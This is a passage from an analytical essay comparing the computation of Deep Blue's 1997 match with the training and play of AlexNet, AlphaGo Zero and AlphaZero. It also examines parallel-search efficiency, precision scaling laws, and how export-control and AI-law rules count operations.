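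Work on Deep Thought, the team's previous machine, suggests how much computation a fuller tuning would have taken. In 1988 its builders fitted roughly 100 parameters to 868 grandmaster games. Anantharaman (1997), a former member of the team, later tuned a software version of the program on a database of master games to match the master's move as often as possible. When he started from scratch, about a week of tuning was enough to reach 98 per cent of the performance of the evaluation function. When he started from the best existing weights, the program gained 34 rating points, equivalent to scoring about 55 per cent against the earlier version.

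A mid-1990s workstation could plausibly run 100 million instructions a second, or about 6 × 10^13 in a week. This is only a rough guide to the computation used to tune Deep Blue, which had far more parameters and whose team tuned only some of them automatically. But if the tuning took a similar amount, Deep Blue would be close to TD-Gammon on the chart and thousands of times below AlexNet. The objection is therefore correct, and "NA" is a better entry than zero. However, adding a point for Deep Blue would hardly change the chart's overall pattern, and readers could easily mistake it for a measure of the machine that beat Kasparov.

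### Knowledge that people put in

Deep Blue's engineers and the grandmasters who advised them spent years deciding which features of a position matter and how much. TD-Gammon had to work out such values by playing, and the chart counts every operation this took but nothing for the work people did on Deep Blue. In a 2019 forum discussion of OpenAI's analysis, under a post titled *On AI and Compute*, a commenter remarked that AlphaZero had gained far more experience in training than Stockfish, the conventional program it beat. Stockfish had no training phase at that time, the commenter added, but one could think of all the human knowledge in it as a form of training.

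Counting this human work as computation would give absurd results, because both totals would consist almost entirely of guesses about brains. At Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions a second for the brain, one person does as many operations in 78 minutes as AlexNet's entire training run. Any reasonable allowance for the years of work on Deep Blue would therefore put its total far above that of AlexNet's training run. But people also labelled AlexNet's 1.2 million training photographs. Even at one second per photograph, the labelling would come to 1.2 × 10^20 operations, about 250 times the training run itself.

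OpenAI's rule is consistent, since it leaves out human work for every system on the chart. Its effect is still uneven, because some systems needed much more human work than others. The more knowledge people supply, the less a machine has to learn, and the lower its training compute can be for a given level of play. A low figure may therefore mean that a system is weak, that its method is efficient, or that people did most of the work in advance.

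One could instead measure the human contribution by the computation a machine would need to learn the same thing. In Anantharaman's experiment, learning one part of that knowledge, the weights, took about a week of computing, but people had already written the list of features to weigh. AlphaZero had to discover both the features and their importance, and it played 44 million games of chess to do so. Part of the difference in computation reflects the knowledge in the feature list. But AlphaZero also became a much stronger player than Deep Thought, so comparing the two runs doesn't show how much computation learning the list alone would take.

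### The final run and the work before it

Developers of large networks usually try out designs on a small scale, abandon runs that go wrong, and repeat others with different settings before they get a model right. A figure for training compute normally covers only the run that produced the published model. Epoch AI includes the training of any earlier model that the final one builds on and records later fine-tuning separately, but its rules have no category for experiments and failed attempts.

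The entry for neural architecture search on OpenAI's chart shows how much a total can depend on which training runs are counted. In neural architecture search, a program designs networks automatically by training many candidates and keeping the features of those that do well. OpenAI's calculation covers 12,800 networks, each trained with 50 passes through 50,000 images, and comes to 1.9 million petaFLOP. Training just one of these networks takes about 150 petaFLOP, less than a third of AlexNet's total. The whole search counts because a program carried it out as part of the published method. If researchers had tried the same 12,800 designs by hand and published only the best, the total under the usual rule would have been about 150 petaFLOP.

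A good practical reason to count only the final run is that developers usually publish enough about it for outsiders to check the total, while they seldom describe failed runs in the same detail. Failed runs also contribute nothing directly to the finished model's parameters. They do affect its quality, because developers learn from them which designs work, much as Deep Blue's team learned from test games before redesigning the evaluation function.

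If all development counted, Deep Blue's total would be considerable. It would include the overnight checks of the opening book and the practice matches against grandmasters, after which the team corrected the machine's weaknesses. Nobody has published a record of the hours spent on this work or on the experiments behind AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, so the totals are unknown. Counting Deep Blue's preparation but only the final run for the neural networks would make the gap between them look smaller than it was.

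## The case that operation counts do not carry over between machines

Moravec's rating and OpenAI's totals both depend on the assumption that an operation on one machine can stand in for an operation on another. Sceptics reject this because a thousand slow processors may be unable to do what one fast processor does, even if together they perform more operations a second. They also point out that the operations themselves differ, since multiplying two 64-bit numbers, multiplying two 8-bit numbers and looking up a table entry on a chess chip take different amounts of circuitry and achieve different things.

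### A thousand slow computers against one fast one

The argument about slow processors comes from a comment under *On AI and Compute*, the 2019 forum post about OpenAI's analysis. The commenter compares one computer running at 100 MFLOPS (100 million FLOP/s) with a cluster of 1,000 computers running at 1 MFLOPS each. The cluster has ten times the total speed, but the single computer will always be faster on many problems, so total FLOP/s isn't enough to judge which machine is better.

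Amdahl's law, which goes back to a 1967 argument by the computer designer Gene Amdahl, shows when the single computer wins. Suppose that a share *s* of a job has to run step by step on one computer, and that the rest divides evenly among *n* computers. The speed-up over one computer of the same kind is then

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

A job of 100 billion operations, of which 1 per cent can't be divided, takes the fast computer 1,000 seconds. In the cluster, one slow computer takes 1,000 seconds to do the indivisible billion operations while the other 999 wait. The cluster then does the remaining 99 billion in 99 seconds, for a total of 1,099 seconds. Adding more slow computers would shorten only the 99 seconds. The cluster is faster than the single computer only if the indivisible share is below about 0.9 per cent. At 0.1 per cent it is five times as fast, and at 5 per cent it is only a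 fifth as fast.

Amdahl's law overestimates the speedup from adding computers because it ignores the time they spend exchanging data, which the commenter regards as the usual bottleneck in large systems. The more computers share a job, the more they may have to communicate, and beyond some point an extra computer can slow the job down.

In the example, though, both machines perform the same 100 billion operations. The cluster's rated speed of a billion operations a second is misleading, because the cluster achieves only 91 million. The objection therefore does not apply to a comparison of operations actually performed. The sceptics have a stronger case when dividing a job changes the number of operations it takes, as happens with alpha-beta search.

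### Why Deep Blue's search was hard to divide

In the four-position tree used earlier to explain alpha-beta pruning, the program could skip Black's second reply to move B only because it had already finished with move A. If two processors examine A and B at the same time, the one examining B doesn't yet have A's value of 3, so it scores both replies. The two processors score four positions in the time one processor takes to score two. A single processor would have scored only three positions, so doubling the hardware makes the search only 1.5 times as fast and increases the number of positions scored by a third.

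Deep Blue's software avoided some of this waste. At many points in the tree, it finished searching the first move before handing out the alternatives to other processors. It also searched in rounds, each a ply deeper than the last, and all the processors had to finish one round before any could start the next. Waiting reduces unnecessary work but leaves chips idle, and any alpha-beta search divided among processors involves some of both.

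Campbell and colleagues describe several other losses:

- Parts of the tree that looked alike could differ greatly in size, because of forcing lines. When a chip had examined more than 8,000 positions without finishing, its host could abort the search and divide that part of the tree again in software.
- Workers lost time waiting for the master processor, so each kept a second job ready to start.
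- Workers didn't exchange results directly. They generally passed the most expensive ones up to the master.
- The chips had no table of positions already searched, so two of them could search the same position, reached by different orders of moves.

The team measured the combined effect on a small version of the machine, with one host processor and 24 chips. In positions with many long forcing lines, the 24 chips were about 7 times as fast as a single chip, an efficiency of about 30 per cent. In quieter positions they were 18 times as fast, or 75 per cent. For the full machine the team had only indirect evidence, which suggested an efficiency of about 8 per cent in tactical positions and 12 per cent in quiet ones. At those efficiencies, the 480 chips would have done the work of about 38 to 58 chips running without losses.

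Amdahl's law fits only some of these figures. In quiet positions, a speed-up of 18 on 24 chips implies that about 1.4 per cent of the work cannot be divided among chips. The law would then predict a speed-up of 60 on 480 chips, close to the estimated 58. In tactical positions, the indivisible share works out at about 11 per cent and the predicted speed-up is only 9, far below the estimated 38. One likely reason is that the law assumes a job of fixed size, whereas the full machine searched much larger trees, which offer more work to divide. The close match for quiet positions may be partly luck.

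The machine was inefficient partly because the team chose to work on chess knowledge instead of the search software. The number of operations it used on a given position also varied. Small differences in timing changed which processor got which job, so two searches of the same position could examine different parts of the tree.

### Games that run side by side

Self-play training is much easier to divide among processors than alpha-beta search, in which a result in one branch can make the work on another worthless. A processor needs only a copy of the network to play a game, and afterward it sends back only a record of the game. No game depends on the result of another being played at the same time, and each remains a useful training example whatever happens in the others. AlphaZero's developers could therefore use 5,000 TPUs to generate games, and twice as many would have produced nearly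 twice as many games an hour.

The updates to the network are harder to divide. AlphaGo Zero's shorter run needed 700,000 of them, each starting from the parameters produced by the previous one. Several processors can share the 2,048 positions in one update, but they have to combine their results before the next update begins. But the updates are a small part of the total computation. The games contained about a billion positions with up to 1,600 forward passes each, or up to 1.6 trillion passes in total. The updates used 1.4 billion positions, each requiring about as much computation as three passes, which comes to roughly 0.3 per cent of that figure.

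Self-play loses some efficiency because some games come from a slightly outdated copy of the network and the moves within each game must be played in order. Even so, a large cluster's rated speed is a much better guide to its useful output in self-play than in alpha-beta search. Two clusters with the same FLOP/s could differ severalfold in useful output if one of them ran a program like Deep Blue's.

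### Counting useful work, or measuring communication

One reply to the sceptics is to count only useful work, meaning the operations that a single processor would have needed to get the same result. Deep Blue did the useful work of 38 to 58 chips, each searching 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. That gives 77 to 144 million positions a second, compared with the sustained speed of 200 million that Hsu gives. At his 10,000 to 40,000 instructions per position, the machine's general-purpose equivalent falls from 2–8 trillion instructions a second to 0.8–5.8 trillion. The correction is less than a factor of three, smaller than the fourfold uncertainty about instructions per position.

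The same figures give a rough idea of how many positions Deep Blue searched unnecessarily. In quiet positions, it examined close to 200 million a second, which would take 80 to 100 chips running at full speed, but it finished its searches only about as fast as 58 chips would have. Between a quarter and two fifths of the positions it examined were therefore unnecessary. In tactical positions, the same calculation gives between almost none and a quarter. One would expect more waste in tactical positions than in quiet ones, so the efficiency estimates are probably too rough to measure it.

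OpenAI's method of calculating operations from a neural network's design already counts useful work, because the total is the same whether one processor does the work or a thousand share it.

Useful work is hard to measure for a search, however, because someone has to run the same job on one processor as a baseline. Deep Blue's team could do this for 24 chips but not properly for 480. The result also depends on the test positions, as the difference between 30 and 75 per cent shows.

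Another reply is to measure communication directly. In the forum thread, the post's author cites estimates in traversed edges per second, or TEPS. To measure this, a program starts at one point in a huge network and follows every connecting line, or edge, to the neighbouring points, then to their neighbours, and so on. The score is the number of edges it follows each second. The task involves hardly any arithmetic, and the machine spends most of its time fetching data from other parts of its memory. The post's author recalled that, for comparisons with the brain, the communication figures didn't differ meaningfully from those for processing speed.

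TEPS (traversed edges per second) suits problems that resemble searching a large network of connected points, unlike Deep Blue's chess or neural network training. A chess chip holds the whole board in its own circuits while it searches, and a training program uses each number many times once a processor has fetched it. Deep Blue also has no TEPS score, because the Graph 500 list, which established the measure, began only in 2010.

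A compromise is to add the time for arithmetic to the time for fetching data. Suppose a machine can perform a billion operations a second and fetch a billion bytes a second. A program that needs one byte for every ten operations runs at 910 million operations a second. One that needs one byte per operation runs at 500 million, and one that needs eight bytes per operation runs at 111 million. This method describes real machines better than a single peak speed, but it gives each machine a different rating for each kind of program. Moravec had already accepted this when he gave Deep Blue one rating for chess and another for everything else.

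### Long numbers and short ones

The sceptics' other argument applies even to a single processor doing a single job. A multiplication circuit works much like long multiplication on paper, multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other. Two 8-bit whole numbers require 8 × 8 = 64 one-bit products, and two 64-bit whole numbers require 64 × 64 = 4,096. A chip of a given size can therefore hold many more 8-bit multipliers than 64-bit ones. Google's first TPU, the type on which AlphaZero played its training games, has 65,536 multipliers for 8-bit numbers. The circuits on Deep Blue's chip that find captures only pass signals from square to square, without multiplying anything.

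OpenAI counts all multiplications equally, regardless of how many bits the numbers have. Whether this is a mistake depends on how well training works with shorter numbers. Storing a number in fewer bits means rounding it. If the largest parameter in a group is 0.7 and each parameter has to fit into 4 bits, the available values are about 0.1 apart, and 0.234 becomes 0.2. With 8 bits, the values are about 0.0055 apart, and 0.234 becomes 0.231. Training makes many small adjustments to the parameters, so coarse rounding could seriously disrupt it.

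Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, measured the damage by training 465 language models, at precisions from 3 to 16 bits. Most had between 30 and 220 million parameters and learned from 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The researchers found that a shorter number has about the same effect as a smaller model. In their formula the loss is

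*A*/*M*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*,

where *D* is the number of tokens, *M* is the effective size of the model, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. If all the numbers have *P* bits, the effective size is approximately

*M* = *N*(1 − e^(−*P*/γ))³,

where *N* is the actual number of parameters and γ another fitted constant. The cube is there because three kinds of number lose bits: the parameters, the intermediate results that pass between layers, and stored results that the model uses to look back at earlier text. The fitted version has a separate γ and a small offset for each kind.

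With those fitted values, a model keeps about 99 per cent of its effective size at 16 bits, 83 per cent at 8 bits and 19 per cent at 4 bits. An 8-bit model therefore performs about as well as a 16-bit model five sixths its size, which would take five sixths as many operations to train on the same data. By this measure, an 8-bit operation is worth about 0.83 of a 16-bit operation, and a 4-bit operation about 0.19.

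Kumar and colleagues assume that the computing resources an operation uses are proportional to its number of bits. An 8-bit operation then does 83 per cent of the work of a 16-bit operation with half the resources, so it is more efficient. A 4-bit operation is less efficient, because it does 19 per cent of the work with a quarter of the resources. The researchers calculate that 7 to 8 bits is the best choice, and test results on models with up to 1.6 billion parameters were consistent with this.

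The researchers call their findings "suggestive rather than prescriptive", with good reason. Their models were small, and they simulated short numbers on hardware that computed with longer ones. They also rounded numbers only in the forward pass, but getting the full saving requires shortening them in the backward pass too. In practice, halving the precision usually makes training less than twice as fast.

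Better training methods lowered the best precision from 7 or 8 bits to about 4 within a few months. *QuEST* (2025) presents a method that remains stable even when parameters and intermediate results have one bit each. It also describes precision by its effect on a model's effective size, and finds that 4 bits is slightly better than 3 and consistently better than any higher precision. According to *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), training systems published in 2023 and 2024 had already used low precision aggressively on trillions of tokens without losing accuracy, although theory lags behind practice.

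Some of the work on very short numbers has little to do with how much computation training takes. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) studies models whose parameters have few bits during training, and uses a formula in which each additional bit adds less to a model's effective size. Kumar and colleagues point out that shortening only the parameters saves no computation in training, because the processor still does the multiplications at high precision. The benefit is that the finished model takes up less memory.

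Ignoring precision looks like a small error for the training runs of the 2010s, because going from 32 bits to 16 reduces a model's effective size by less than 1 per cent, by the fitted formula. AlphaZero's 8-bit chips are a different case, because they played games with a network that other processors had trained. Kumar and colleagues also rounded models after training, and found that this did more harm to models trained on more data, but that even for very heavily trained models it mattered only at around 5 bits and below. If the same is true of a network that plays chess, 8 bits were enough.

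### How governments convert between precisions

Governments that restrict exports by computing power have had to rate very different computers on one scale. In the 1990s the United States used Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) raised the supercomputer threshold from 195 Mtops. The *Commerce Control List* (2001), which sets out the goods subject to control, still used CTP.

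To calculate CTP, an exporter first takes the rate at which each processor adds or multiplies. A floating-point operation counts in full, and an integer addition counts for a third. The exporter then multiplies the rate by a word-length factor of

1/3 + (number of bits)/96.

The word-length factor is 1 for 64 bits, 2/3 for 32 bits and 1/2 for 16 bits. A processor that performs 100 million 64-bit floating-point additions a second therefore has a rating of 100 Mtops. A processor that can only add 16-bit integers, also at 100 million a second, has a rating of 100 × 1/3 × 1/2, or about 17 Mtops.

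CTP also adjusts for parallel processing. If the processors don't share memory, the first counts in full, the next 31 at 75 per cent, the next 32 at 60 per cent, the next 192 at 45 per cent and all others at 30 per cent. These percentages are lower if the links between processors carry less than 20 million bytes a second. With fast enough links, the forum commenter's 1,000 slow computers would rate 353 Mtops, and the single fast one 100. This reduces the cluster's advantage from a factor of 10 to 3.5, but the formula can't account for the jobs on which the cluster would be slower. For 480 equal processors, the formula gives 197 times the rating of one, an efficiency of 41 per cent, whereas Deep Blue achieved about 8 to 12 per cent.

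The computer industry complained that Mtops no longer reflected new technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. In 2006 the government adopted Adjusted Peak Performance, which counts only floating-point additions and multiplications of 64 bits or more. Officials considered this the most meaningful measure for export control and wanted to end the "inflation" that short numbers had caused in CTP, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

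Chips for neural networks made short numbers important again. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is

2 × (trillions of multiply-adds a second) × (bits per number).

Google's first TPU, which the company began using in 2015, has 65,536 multipliers running at 700 million cycles a second, which gives 45.9 trillion multiply-adds a second. Its TPP is 2 × 45.9 × 8 = 734, where the 2 counts each multiply-add as two operations and the 8 is the bit length. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment, Advanced Computing*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists TPP thresholds of 1,600, 2,400 and 4,800. The two lower thresholds apply only to chips that also have enough performance per unit of area. The first TPU would fall below all three.

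Multiplying by the number of bits makes it harder to evade the limit by quoting performance at a different precision. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits has a TPP of 4,800 either way. But the rule has little to do with how useful the operations are in training. Under the rule, an 8-bit operation counts as half of a 16-bit one, while under the formula of Kumar and colleagues it counts as about 0.83 of one.

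The 2023 rules also dropped communication as a criterion. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the earlier version had considered how fast chips could exchange data, and Nvidia had designed chips for the Chinese market around this limit. The removal shows that a separate limit on communication was easy to design around, not that communication is unimportant for training.

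Laws on AI training also differ in which operations they count. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" for most models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's 2025 law on frontier models uses the same wording. Under that wording, an 8-bit integer addition and a 64-bit floating-point multiplication each count as one operation. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 and counts only floating-point operations, defined as "any mathematical operation or assignment" that involves floating-point numbers. Read literally, this definition excludes integer arithmetic but includes copying a floating-point number, which AI researchers don't normally count.

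The table shows how much each rule counts an operation, with a 64-bit floating-point operation set to 1.

| Rule | 16-bit floating-point operation | 8-bit integer operation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's totals | 1 | 1 |
| Composite Theoretical Performance | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Adjusted Peak Performance | 0 | 0 |
| Total Processing Performance | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| California's threshold | 1 | 1 |
| EU threshold, read literally | 1 | 0 |

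These differences partly reflect different purposes. An export rule restricts chips based on what a buyer could do with them, so it uses peak speed. A training threshold applies to the total computation a developer actually used, so it doesn't need to account for idle processors.

### Rating a chess chip by the official rules

Deep Blue's chess chip has an Adjusted Peak Performance of zero because it does no 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. Its Total Processing Performance (TPP) is also zero or nearly zero because it looks up and adds values instead of multiplying them.

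CTP is more promising, since it covers integer additions and has a provision for special-purpose logic. The chip's clock cycle lasts 40 to 50 nanoseconds. If it performed one 16-bit addition per cycle, it would do 20 to 25 million additions a second and have a rating of 3.3 to 4.2 Mtops. Hsu puts the chip at 25 to 100 billion instructions a second, or 6,000 to 30,000 times as much. The chip contains more than one adder, so the proper rating would be higher, but even with 100 adders working in every cycle, Hsu's figure would be at least 60 times the rating.

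The provision for special-purpose logic applies only to processors that use no standard arithmetic or logic operations, so the chess chip doesn't strictly qualify. If it did, the exporter would multiply the number of results per second by the number of bits involved and divide by 64. If each position counts as one result and the board is stored in 4 bits for each of its 64 squares, 2 to 2.5 million positions per second come to 8 to 10 Mtops. Counting only the 16 bits of the final score gives about 0.5 to 0.6 Mtops. The rule doesn't specify which bits to count, and either figure would make the chess hardware look trivial. One of Deep Blue's host processors can perform 240 million 64-bit additions per second, so it alone would rate at least 240 Mtops, more than its 16 chess chips combined.

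The training thresholds can't be used to rate the chip either, because they apply to operations used to train a model, and Deep Blue's chips chose moves. Even if playing counted, California's wording would cover the chip's integer additions, but it would be unclear whether a table look-up or a signal crossing the move generator is an operation. The answer makes no practical difference at this scale, because at Hsu's sustained 8 trillion instructions a second, Deep Blue would have to run for about 400,000 years to reach 10^26.

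All of these rules rate a machine by standard arithmetic, which makes up nearly all of a neural network's computation but very little of a chess chip's. The sceptics' objection therefore weakens comparisons among training runs much less than comparisons with Deep Blue. The rules that count both 8-bit and 64-bit arithmetic differ in how they weigh the two by about a factor of eight at most, while trends in training compute span many powers of ten. For the chess chip, the possible ratings run from zero to 100 billion operations a second. All the high figures are based on estimates of what an ordinary computer would need to do the chip's job, and no official measure allows such estimates.

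## The comparison worked out in numbers

Deep Blue's designers rated it by speed, so its total computation for the 1997 match has to be calculated. The totals for AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero are published estimates. The other totals and all the ratios below are calculated from published inputs. These calculations count one instruction on an ordinary computer as one operation, which is roughly fair for computers of the late 1990s.

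### Deep Blue's six games

Deep Blue made about 262 moves in the six games, according to the game records. Each side initially had two hours for 40 moves, or three minutes a move, which gives 262 × 180 ≈ 47,000 seconds, or 13 hours. Campbell and colleagues explain that the program kept a considerable reserve of time for technical trouble, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower. Moves from the opening book took almost no time, but the program spent most of the time they saved on later moves, because before each search it divided the time left by the number of moves left.

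At the sustained speed of 200 million positions a second, and with Hsu's 10,000 to 40,000 instructions per position, the match comes to

47,000 × 200 million × (10,000 to 40,000) ≈ 0.9 to 3.8 × 10^17 instructions.

As a check, multiplying Hsu's figure of close to 40 billion positions per move by 262 moves gives about 1.0 × 10^13 positions, compared with 9.4 × 10^12 in this calculation.

The average speed reported for the match was lower, at 126 million positions a second, which reduces the total to between 0.6 × 10^17 and 2.4 × 10^17. This average covers only searches of more than a minute, but those must have taken up most of the 13 hours, so it is probably the better figure to use. Even if Deep Blue had kept up its highest sustained speed in the match, 330 million positions a second, for all six games, the total would be no more than 6.2 × 10^17.

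Many chess programs also search during the opponent's turn (called pondering). Campbell and colleagues don't say how much Deep Blue did this. If it searched throughout Kasparov's turns, and he used as much time as it did, the total would double. At the average speed, the doubled total would be 1.2 to 4.8 × 10^17, about the same as the first estimate.

### Set beside AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero

By OpenAI's count, based on the network's design, training AlexNet took 4.7 × 10^17 operations. That is 1.2 to 5 times the match total at Deep Blue's sustained speed, and 2 to 8 times the total at its average speed. If the match total also includes pondering (searching during the opponent's turn), the two could be equal. The 1997 match and the 2012 training run that made neural networks famous therefore used the same amount of computation to within a factor of ten.

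Deep Blue ran at 2 to 8 trillion operations a second, while AlexNet's two graphics processors averaged 1 trillion over about five and a half days of training. AlexNet's total is still larger because its training lasted ten times as long as Deep Blue's thinking time in the match. Deep Blue would have reached the same total after 16 to 65 hours of continuous search.

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) puts AlphaGo Zero's training at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1,860 × 8.64 × 10^19 ≈ 1.6 × 10^23 operations. This is about 340,000 times AlexNet's total, consistent with OpenAI's statement that the increase was more than 300,000-fold. It is also between 430,000 and 1.7 million times Deep Blue's match total at sustained speed, and between 680,000 and 2.7 million times the total at average speed. Deep Blue would have had to search for 640 to 2,500 years to perform as many operations.

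Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* lists AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, another of DeepMind's Go programs, as the first models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Each used over ten times as much compute as any earlier model. Even at that threshold, AlphaGo Zero would have used at least 260,000 times as many operations as Deep Blue did in its match at the sustained speed.

### How far the counting rules move the ratio

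The table shows what happens to the ratios when someone counts Deep Blue's operations differently. Every row assumes 47,000 seconds of search.

| What counts as Deep Blue's computation | Match total | AlphaGo Zero's training ÷ match | AlexNet's training ÷ match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles of the chess chips, ten per position | 9.4 × 10^13 | 1.7 billion | 5,000 |
| The host computer only, at 11.38 billion FLOP/s | 5.4 × 10^14 | 300 million | 880 |
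| 200 million positions/s, 2,000 instructions each | 1.9 × 10^16 | 8.5 million | 25 |
| 126 million positions/s, 10,000–40,000 instructions each | 0.6–2.4 × 10^17 | 0.7–2.7 million | 2–8 |
| 200 million positions/s, 10,000–40,000 instructions each | 0.9–3.8 × 10^17 | 0.4–1.7 million | 1.2–5 |
| All 480 chips at top speed, 40,000 instructions each | 2.3 × 10^18 | 71,000 | 0.2 |

The ratio for AlphaGo Zero varies by a factor of more than 20,000, but on every estimate its training used far more computation than the match. Whether AlexNet's training also used more depends on how the match's computation is estimated. It used hundreds of times as much as the match based on the host computer's benchmark speed, but a fifth as much based on the chips' top speed.

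The first two rows leave out nearly all the work that the chess chips did, and the last counts chips that were idle. The last row also compares a theoretical maximum for Deep Blue with an estimate of what AlphaGo Zero's processors actually did. If those processors ran at 33 per cent of their peak speed, as OpenAI usually assumes for graphics processors, they could have performed three times as many operations, and comparing peak with peak would give a ratio of about 210,000 instead of 71,000.

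The comparison also depends on whether computation is counted in instructions or arithmetic operations, because a modern processor can apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, list an Intel server processor with 18 cores, each running at 2.3 billion cycles a second. Its peak speed is 1.3 trillion FLOP/s, or about 31 operations per core per cycle. One instruction on this processor can therefore perform perhaps ten or more operations.

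Neural networks benefit fully from such instructions because they repeat the same multiplications and additions on long rows of numbers. A chess search benefits much less because each step depends on what it has just found. Counting instructions on the Intel processor would shrink AlphaGo Zero's lead by a factor of ten or more and would probably put AlexNet's total below Deep Blue's. Assuming one operation per instruction is appropriate for estimating how hard each job would have been for a 1997 computer, but the neural networks' totals need this correction for a 2015 computer.

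The choice of a whole match as the unit is also arbitrary. AlphaGo Zero's training used 110 million to 450 million times as much computation as Deep Blue's search for a single three-minute move. If Deep Blue had played more matches, the ratio to its total search would be smaller than the one in the table.

### Playing against playing

Comparing Deep Blue with AlphaZero during play keeps the game and the kind of use the same. AlphaZero played Stockfish on a machine with four first-generation TPUs and 44 CPU cores (DeepMind, 2018).

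Jouppi and colleagues give the first TPU a peak speed of 92 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so four of them could reach 368 trillion. Deep Blue's sustained speed was equivalent to 2 to 8 trillion instructions a second, which makes AlphaZero's machine 46 to 184 times as fast. This again compares a peak with an achieved speed. (On 16-bit numbers the chip runs at a quarter of its top speed, and the gap would be 12 to 46.)

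Google's measurements show how much the achieved speed can differ from the peak. Jouppi and colleagues tested six networks that represented 95 per cent of the company's use of the chip, and the speeds ranged from 2.8 to 86 trillion operations a second. Two of the six were convolutional networks, the type AlphaZero uses, which apply the same small set of parameters at every point of a board or image. One ran at 86 trillion operations a second and the other at only 14 trillion. The slower network used the chip's multipliers less than half of the time, and even then only about half of them did useful work.

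One of the two convolutional networks came from AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, and the other from an image classifier called Inception. The researchers don't say which was faster, but it was probably AlphaGo's. The faster network has only convolutional layers, while the slower one also has pooling layers, which shrink an image as it passes through and are typical of classifiers. The faster network's speed of 86 trillion excludes the time the TPU spent exchanging data with its host computer. Including that time makes the run 51 per cent longer and lowers the speed to about 57 trillion.

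If each of AlphaZero's four TPUs achieved between 14 and 86 trillion operations a second, the machine was 7 to 170 times as fast as Deep Blue. At 57 trillion, the ratio is about 30 to 110. The ratio of peak speeds, with all of Deep Blue's chips running at their fastest, is 8 to 31. AlphaZero's machine was thus most likely tens of times as fast as Deep Blue during play, whereas AlphaGo Zero's training took at least hundreds of thousands of times as much computation as Deep Blue's match. If the 44 ordinary cores in AlphaZero's machine were similar to those in the Intel processor that Google tested, their combined theoretical peak was about 3 trillion FLOP/s, comparable to Deep Blue's speed even without the TPUs.

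The gap is smaller still for a single move. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero one minute per move and did not let it search during its opponent's turn, whereas Deep Blue had about three minutes. AlphaZero therefore performed 3 × 10^15 to 2 × 10^16 operations per move and Deep Blue 4 × 10^14 to 1.4 × 10^15, so AlphaZero performed between 2 and 57 times as many.

Counting positions reverses the result. AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second, while Deep Blue searched 2,500 times as many a second and 7,500 times as many per move. At 57 trillion operations a second for each TPU, AlphaZero used nearly 3 billion operations per position, 70,000 to 300,000 times Hsu's estimate for Deep Blue's chip.

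### Learning chess against playing it

AlphaZero's chess training is closer to Deep Blue's task than the training of AlexNet or AlphaGo Zero is. Silver and colleagues report that the AlphaZero run took nine hours, which fits their other timings. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours and 300,000 of its 700,000 updates, and at that pace the whole run would take a little over nine hours.

The number of games can also be checked. During training the program ran 800 simulations per move in 40 milliseconds, or 20,000 simulations a second. That is exactly a quarter of the speed of the four-TPU match machine, so the 40 milliseconds must refer to a single TPU. At that rate, the 5,000 TPUs that generated the games could choose about 4 billion moves in nine hours. This works out to 92 moves for each of the 44 million games, counting both sides, which is close to the average of 87 in Deep Blue's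 games against Kasparov.

At 14 to 86 trillion operations a second per TPU, the self-play comes to

5,000 × 32,400 seconds × (14 to 86 trillion) ≈ 0.2 to 1.4 × 10^22 operations.

Updating the network adds only about 0.3 per cent to this, as it did for AlphaGo Zero.

AlphaZero's chess training therefore used 6,000 to 150,000 times as much computation as Deep Blue's match. At 57 trillion operations a second, the range narrows to between 24,000 and 98,000. The difference comes from the hardware, since one TPU was perhaps 2 to 43 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue, and DeepMind used 5,000 of them. The training took nine hours, less than the 13 hours that Deep Blue had for its moves. The TPUs ran about 3.2 trillion simulations, each of which evaluated at most one position, while Deep Blue searched between 5.9 and 9.4 trillion positions in its six games. So AlphaZero learned chess from at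 most about half as many positions as Deep Blue examined, but used far more computation on each.

The same timings can be used to check Carey's total for AlphaGo Zero. In Go, AlphaZero took 200 milliseconds for 800 simulations, or 4,000 a second on one TPU, so each position required at most 23 billion operations. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run involved up to 1.6 trillion passes through its network. If that network was the same size as AlphaZero's, the run took at most about 4 × 10^22 operations, less than a quarter of Carey's total.

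Carey's figure therefore probably describes the longer of AlphaGo Zero's two published runs. Silver and colleagues mention that AlphaGo Zero ultimately trained for 100 times the eight hours AlphaZero needed to overtake an earlier version of AlphaGo, or about a month. For the three-day run, the ratio to Deep Blue's match is no more than about 100,000 to 400,000, instead of a million.

### The comparisons side by side

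The table uses Deep Blue's sustained speed of 200 million positions a second and 10,000 to 40,000 instructions per position. Each ratio is the neural network's figure divided by Deep Blue's.

| What is compared | Deep Blue | Neural network | Ratio | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The match and AlexNet's training (totals) | 0.9–3.8 × 10^17 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 1.2–5 | Did a famous training run of 2012 take more computation than the 1997 match? |
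| Deep Blue at play and AlexNet in training (operations/s) | 2–8 trillion | 1 trillion | 0.1–0.5 | Which of these two machines worked faster? |
| The match and AlphaGo Zero's training (totals) | 0.9–3.8 × 10^17 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 0.4–1.7 million | How much larger was one of the biggest training runs of 2017? |
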